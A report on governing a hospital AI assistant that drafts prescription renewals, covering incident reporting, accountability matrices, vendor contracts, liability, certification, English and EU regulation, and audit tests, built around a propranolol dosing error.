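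A category for AI-related incidents will help only if the person filing the report knows that AI was involved. The renewal network can do better by having its incident form look up the prescription and fill in the assistant's request number.

### Where to report an incident, and what each route misses

| Route | What it collects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to | Software that is not a device, and many near misses |
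| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI | Most injuries from AI in medical devices, which other EU rules cover |
| Patient-safety organisations | Hospitals' confidential reports, including near misses | Incidents that hospitals choose not to report |

**FDA device reports.** If a device may have contributed to a death, an American hospital has ten working days to report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. It has the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to prove the cause first. The duty doesn't apply to software outside the legal definition of a device, and the renewal assistant may fall outside it. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* quotes an ECRI officer as saying that the year's top hazard isn't a medical device.

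The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. Under the draft guidance, a hospital should inform the provider within 24 hours. For AI in medical devices, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a fourfold overdose would normally fall under the EU's separate rules for medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

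Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance treats software updates and changed log files as possible alterations. An American hospital has good reason to do the same. It should stop a faulty release immediately but keep an exact copy, because a developer who repairs the only copy may destroy the evidence.

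**Voluntary reporting.** The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI urge hospitals in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, without identifying the patient or the hospital. These events include near misses and serious drops in performance after an update. Hospitals can report to patient-safety organisations, which collect such reports under federal rules, or through the Joint Commission's own process for serious events.

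According to the guidance, voluntary reports spread lessons between hospitals without imposing a regulatory burden that could hold back innovation. Confidentiality may also encourage a hospital to admit a mistake it would hide from a regulator. But nobody can calculate an error rate from voluntary reports, since a rise in reports may reflect more faults or just more willingness to report them. Patients also can't look up whether their hospital's assistant has failed elsewhere.

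ECRI (2026) extended its reporting network to AI errors in August, and by November it had begun to receive reports. It also has an FDA contract to track AI-enabled devices in American hospitals, for which ECRI (2026) will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results in a monitoring tool. The contract covers only devices, and the results are some way off because ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027.

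The network should therefore report the propranolol incident to a patient-safety organisation and to the vendor, and ask its lawyers whether the FDA's rules apply. Other hospitals that use the vendor's assistant with a similar prompt may have the same fault, so the purchase contract should require the vendor to warn them within a day, without naming the network or its patients.

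## Assigning responsibility and checking that the controls work

The propranolol error got past a checking program that ignored units and a test set that contained no liquids. The people who built those controls believed the controls worked, and nobody else had the job of checking. A hospital needs to name people to run its controls and different people to test them.

### Who decides, runs, checks and answers

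In the renewal network, an oversight committee of clinicians, managers and technical staff decides whether clinics may use the assistant and at which permission level. The system owner runs the assistant day to day, and the clinical lead, a prescriber, writes the renewal rules. Information security controls the assistant's access, the privacy officer controls which patient data leave the network, and the vendor maintains the software. The internal audit department tests the network's controls, checks everyone else's work and reports to the board, which is accountable for the whole arrangement.

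| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set permission levels and renewal rules | Clinical lead, with pharmacists | Committee chair | Internal audit, against the settings in the checking program |
| Limit the assistant's access | Security engineers | Head of information security | Internal audit, by revoking a credential |
| Control the vendor's use of patient data | Vendor, under the contract | Privacy officer | Internal audit, or an outside auditor at the vendor |
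| Test and release a new version | Vendor and developers | System owner | Lead pharmacist, who can refuse the release |
| Review the monthly sample | Pharmacists | Lead pharmacist | A second pharmacist, who judges some cases again |
| Stop the assistant at night | On-call pharmacist or nursing supervisor | System owner | Internal audit, by an unannounced drill |
| Tell patients about an error | A clinician | Clinical lead | Patient safety officer |
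| Report to the board | System owner | Committee chair | Internal audit, which reports separately |

Each row has only one person in the "answers" column, because two people who share a duty can each assume that the other is doing it. Some published models let people share accountability. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body that works with the government on cybersecurity, includes a matrix of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. For incident response, it makes both the head of information security and the general counsel accountable, and only consults clinical leaders. That suits a data breach, but in the propranolol case it would have made a security chief and a lawyer accountable for the response to a dosing error. The guide does tell hospitals to adapt the matrix.

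The system owner may have championed the assistant, and if she shuts it down, she will have to face colleagues who rely on it. Internal audit therefore needs to be able to report to the board independently of her. Divakaran (2026), in *Clinically Aligned AI Governance*, proposes a similar separation, in which executives and clinical leaders set the purpose, patient-safety and quality staff build the safeguards, and internal audit and regulators check them. The proposal draws on existing frameworks and published cases, and the paper does not report a hospital test of the whole proposal.

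The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommends regular updates to the board on how the hospital uses AI, the results and any possible harm. Boards seem to want these updates. In IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit*, Kevin Dunnahoo, an auditor at the consultancy Protiviti, says many boards now ask for a yearly review of which AI tools the organisation uses and how it controls them. A list of the controls that failed testing, with a repair deadline for each, would be more useful than a list of tools, from which the renewal network's board would have learned very little about liquids.

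### Listing every AI system

A hospital can assign an owner only to a system it knows about. The inventory entry for the renewal assistant lists its owner, its permission level for each task, its current release, the data it reads, every company that receives those data and the date of its last test.

Such a list soon becomes hard to keep by hand. Inova Health, a health system in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. At that rate the list would double in about six months. Inova used to keep it in spreadsheets, with vendors' answers in Word documents, and designed the monitoring for each tool from scratch. It has since helped the company Signal 1 develop a platform with standard sets of measures. Inova's chief data and AI officer says the measures cover about 95%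 of what a typical tool needs, but he is judging a product he helped develop.

Mount Sinai, in New York, has more than 100 AI applications in use and built about a third of them itself. Its assurance laboratory, a team independent of the tools' builders, tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before release, and monitors them afterwards. For each tool, staff may have to map the workflow, design the evaluation, run the tests and set up monitoring. Mount Sinai is trying Signal 1's platform on four very different technologies to see whether it reduces this work without lowering the standard.

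Hospitals usually identify AI when they buy it, so they can easily miss features that arrive in an upgrade to software they already own. The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that EHR systems have switched on AI decision support, and medical devices have received AI in firmware updates, without anyone starting a risk assessment. The Council suggests finding hidden AI by monitoring network traffic to known AI services, checking the software inventory for AI components, and comparing the hospital's devices with the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices.

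Traffic monitoring can't show when the EHR company's own servers send a patient's chart to a language model, because the hospital's network carries only ordinary EHR traffic. The renewal network therefore has to require the vendor to provide release notes that name every new or changed AI feature. Someone then has to read them and keep each feature off until it has an owner. The renewal network should apply the same rule when an existing feature gains new powers, for example when a chart summary starts to propose orders.

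Staff also bring in their own tools, and no inventory will list them all. Security software may detect a clinician using an unapproved chatbot on the hospital's network, but Dunnahoo points out that many products would miss a doctor wearing AI-enabled glasses connected to a phone. Offering an approved tool for the same job gives staff one less reason to hide their use of unapproved ones.

### One central committee or many local ones

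CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, sends AI proposals to one committee of 25 people from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and its religious mission. *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the American Hospital Association's report on one of its meetings, says CommonSpirit tracks 260 active tools and that the committee has rejected 17 proposed uses. CommonSpirit also dropped the vendor of an AI scribe that could not meet its rules on patient data.

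A central committee can compare similar tools, connect complaints from five departments about the same vendor, and refuse a tool that a department badly wants. Its main weakness is lack of time. If a committee at Inova met for two hours a month, it would have ten minutes for each of twelve new features and none for the seventy already running.

Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, lets departments and specialties make more of the decisions. Its chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, argues in Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee can become a choke point and that specialists know best what they need. A case goes to a higher level if it involves any of these triggers:

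- autonomy in dealing with patients
- AI that acts as an agent
- a conflict of interest
- unauthorised use of AI

Local knowledge matters for safety as well as speed. At Intermountain Health, a summarising tool read a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A ward nurse would spot that error immediately, but a committee looking at an average accuracy score would miss it. Intermountain wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee rather than having a separate AI committee, and its local teams aim to decide on a proposal within 30 days.

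Delegation fails if a department doesn't recognise a trigger. Managers could accurately describe the renewal assistant as a tool for clearing paperwork, but overlook that it questions patients and calls other software. The department assessing the tool's risk also hopes to save time by using it.

A mixture of central and departmental approval seems best for the renewal network. One central office keeps the inventory, negotiates contracts and checks a short description of every proposal for triggers that require review by the central committee. Departments approve proposals that have no triggers. The assistant would go to the central committee under either this arrangement or Emory's rules, so the choice of structure mostly affects how quickly a clinic can get tools without triggers, such as one that sorts faxes.

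CommonSpirit's dashboard includes one figure unrelated to AI, the 120 people who died in North American hospital car parks and garages in a year. Its chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, uses the figure to argue that hospitals should not treat AI as uniquely dangerous. The comparison would be stronger if anyone could say how many deaths involved AI. The Veterans Affairs inspectors found that a very large health system could not even identify which records its staff had written with AI.

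### What the contract has to secure

Several of the network's controls depend on the vendor's cooperation, so the network has to secure that cooperation before signing the contract. Most of the time periods below come from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's suggested terms, and the log requirement follows from the lisinopril investigation.

| Subject | Term to ask for | What happens without it |
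|---|---|---|
| Logs | Complete traces in a usable format, for as long as the network keeps its own | Nobody can recover the patient's exact reply or the data that the assistant retrieved |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of planned updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches, with the right to delay, refuse or reverse them | The network learns of a new model from its nightly tests, or from a patient |
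| Incidents | Notice within 24 to 48 hours, help with the investigation and a report on the cause | The vendor repairs the fault and the evidence disappears |
| Data use | No training on patient data without written consent, and no attempt to re-identify patients | Patients' messages may end up in a product for other customers |
| Subcontractors | A current list, notice of changes and the same duties for each company | A supplier that the network has never heard of holds the charts |
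| Audit | The right to inspect the vendor's controls, with penalties for breaches | The network has only the vendor's word |
| Exit | 12 to 18 months' notice of withdrawal, data back within about 30 days in an open format, and proof of deletion | The network keeps a poor product because leaving is too hard |

For any fault that could injure patients, the network should insist on the shorter notice.

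A vendor may refuse some of this. The network could accept an outside auditor's report in place of its own inspection, but it should not give up the logs or the notice of changes. CommonSpirit could walk away from its scribe vendor. A hospital has much less leverage over its EHR company, since leaving would require replacing the whole record system.

### Who may be liable for harm

The propranolol patient who fainted could bring a claim against several parties. The prescriber signed a fourfold dose, and a court could find that a reasonably careful clinician would have noticed it. The network may be liable for its employee's mistake and for its own in releasing a version it had never tested on liquids. The vendor may have supplied a defective checking program. The model supplier is furthest from the patient and will probably argue that it sold a general tool that others instructed badly.

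It is unclear how a court would divide the blame. Much may depend on whether the court treats the assistant as a product, because a patient injured by a defective product may not have to prove that anyone was careless. It is also unclear how closely a clinician must legally check a draft, given that experiments show doctors miss many faulty ones. A court might decide that the prescriber should have caught the error, or that the network should not have relied on her to catch it.

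A contract can determine whether the vendor or the network ultimately pays, but it generally cannot take away the patient's right to sue either one. A small vendor's promise to pay is worth little without insurance, so the network should ask to see the policy.

Good governance may help a hospital in court. The law firm Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* suggests that an outside certificate could serve as evidence of responsible practice, and that organisations without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny. Written rules can also be used against a hospital. If the network promises to respond to a serious fault within 15 minutes but takes two hours, the patient's lawyer can argue that it failed to meet its own standard.

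### What American guidance and certification cover

The 2025 guidance covers seven subjects, including privacy, monitoring, staff training and voluntary incident reporting. It is short and deliberately general, and it sets no error rates or response times. A hospital can follow it without a separate AI team, as long as it puts someone with suitable technical knowledge in charge.

On 27 May 2026, CHAI (2026) released more detailed playbooks in eight areas, including assessing risk, managing outside suppliers and controlling AI throughout its life. More than 150 people from the field helped write them. The playbooks set out baseline controls, which each organisation interprets for its own circumstances.

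The Joint Commission opened a voluntary certification the following week, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that applicants do not need the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation. The certificate applies to the organisation, not its products. The programme also does not judge whether a particular use of AI is appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). The renewal network could therefore earn the certificate with an assistant that confuses milligrams and millilitres, if its committees, policies and monitoring met the standard.

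Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey (2026) announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Its announcement lists what the Joint Commission evaluated, including oversight, privacy, bias, monitoring and training, but gives no results for any AI tool. The announcement is useful to patients because it shows that the organisation has a process for finding faults, but it doesn't show how many the organisation has found.

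### England's clinical safety standards

Two standards in England divide the work between the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that uses it. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the software into use. Under NHS guidance, that organisation must confirm that the manufacturer meets DCB0129 and carry out its own clinical risk assessment. For the renewal assistant, the manufacturer might list a misread unit as a hazard, and the hospital would add that its children's clinic prescribes mostly liquids.

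The current versions of the standards date from 2018, before current AI. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that focus groups found gaps in how the standards cover AI and monitoring after a system is introduced. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026. For now, health bodies must "have regard to" the standards. Newer laws let the government demand full compliance, including from software suppliers, and NHS England expects those powers to be used for future versions.

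Compliance has been poor. Freedom of information requests sent to 239 English health organisations in early 2025 identified 14,848 digital technologies in use. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports that 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. These figures cover all kinds of digital tools, so the rate for AI could be better or worse. They do show that if nobody routinely checks, most hospital software can still lack the safety paperwork more than fifteen years after a detailed national standard was introduced.

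### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU AI Act puts duties directly on a hospital that uses a high-risk system. The hospital must keep logs, follow the provider's instructions, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

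A 2026 amendment delayed all of this. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the delay covers the Act's sections on high-risk requirements and obligations, which include Article 26. The dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as making clear to people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses that the Act lists itself |
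| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for AI systems intended for use by public authorities |

The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the first date did not move. The last date comes from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which also describes an exemption for older systems. A system in the December 2027 group that is already on the market by then comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later. A hospital could therefore use an old system for years without these duties, even though older systems are not obviously safer. The Act also leaves the hospital to decide what adequate oversight means in practice, such as how many drafts a prescriber can review in an hour.

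### Five tests for an inspector

An inspector can use five tests to check whether practice matches the policies and certificates. Internal audit could run these tests in the renewal network once a year and after any major change.

| Test | What the inspector does | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Trace one random case | Picks a signed renewal from the pharmacy's records | Within one working day, staff produce the patient's words, the data retrieved, the release, the rules applied, the original draft, any edits and the approval behind that release |
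| Revoke a credential | Disables the assistant's identity, then tries its current token and any keys left from the pilot | The checking program refuses the very next call, no key works, and the laboratory feed and clinicians' logins keep running |
| Trigger a hand-over at night | Sends "my lip is swollen" from an invented patient at three in the morning, having asked the first clinician not to answer | Emergency advice goes out immediately, the software calls a second clinician after ten minutes, and that clinician accepts the case within another ten |
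| Stop the system | Asks the nursing supervisor on duty to suspend the assistant, without help | Within 15 minutes no new drafts appear and nobody can sign the old ones, urgent sorting still runs, and one person alone cannot restart the assistant |
| Find every patient touched by one version | Names a release from three months ago | Within an hour, staff list every patient, including those with unsigned drafts and handed-over cases, and the list matches a separate count |

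If the inspector chose the random case from the assistant's own log, she could never find a renewal that the log had missed. For the same reason, the separate count in the last test should come from the EHR's record of the charts the assistant opened. She should choose a week when only one release was running, so the two numbers should agree.

Tracing one case shows that staff can reconstruct that renewal, but not that they could reconstruct every renewal. If one trail in ten is broken, a check of one case will still pass 90% of the time, while a check of 30 cases will find no broken trails only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The network could trace one case every month, and 30 before it extends the assistant to a new group of drugs.

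The inspector should run the tests when the most knowledgeable engineer is away, to check that other staff can find the patients without her. The tests interrupt real work, so the inspector should revoke the credential and stop the system during quiet hours, with staff ready to renew urgent prescriptions by hand. As soon as the second clinician accepts the invented patient, the inspector should tell her that it was a test.

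If a trace fails, the network should set a date for the repair and then repeat the test. If nobody can stop the assistant, or the report of the swollen lip reaches no one, the network should suspend the assistant until the test passes, because the other safeguards depend on both of these controls.

### Staff, cost and small hospitals

The English survey provides the best recent count of people doing this work. On average, each organisation had the equivalent of one full-time clinical safety officer. NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, averaged 1.3, and the regional boards that plan services averaged 0.4. Respondents' comments suggested that even these figures were too high, because most officers did the job alongside another one. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* gives 14,747 deployed technologies across the 178 organisations that supplied data,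 or about 83 each. One full-time officer working 1,650 hours a year would have about 20 hours for each technology.

Comparable American figures are hard to find, but the checks can take many staff hours. The renewal network's monthly sample takes a pharmacist 17 hours. If each of Inova's 70 features needed that much time, the checks would occupy about seven full-time people. Many features need far less, which is why a hospital should sort them by risk first, but some need more. AHA describes a telephone assistant that handles over 140,000 patient calls a month at WellSpan Health, a system of nine hospitals. A person reviews every interaction before WellSpan gives the assistant more autonomy. At one minute per call, that would take about 14 full-time reviewers.

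A small hospital can't shrink these checks in proportion to its size. Suppose it receives 200 renewal requests a month. To detect the same rise in disagreements as quickly as the large network, its pharmacist would have to review all 200, which would also take 17 hours. At Utah's hand-over rate, the assistant would draft 144 renewals and save about three minutes on each, or roughly seven hours in total, which is less than half the time spent checking it.

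Small organisations also have fewer staff. CHCANYS, the association of community health centres in New York State, says its members' difficulties include stretched compliance teams, limited IT, staff turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors. The Health Sector Coordinating Council proposes a shorter set of baseline questions for small and rural hospitals. This reduces the paperwork before purchase but doesn't reduce the pharmacist's 17 hours.

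Sharing the work would help more. Ten small hospitals that use the same release could pool their reviewed cases to detect faults that affect them all, and one of them could employ the reviewer for all ten. The English researchers favour a similar division, with central assessment of each product and local management of its risks. Pooling would still miss a fault in one hospital's laboratory feed, so each hospital has to check its own data and practise shutting down its own system.

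A hospital that can't arrange even this should keep the assistant at the support level. It can also add tools more slowly. WellSpan began five years ago with one imaging product and now uses 21 AI tools, fewer than Inova adds in two months.
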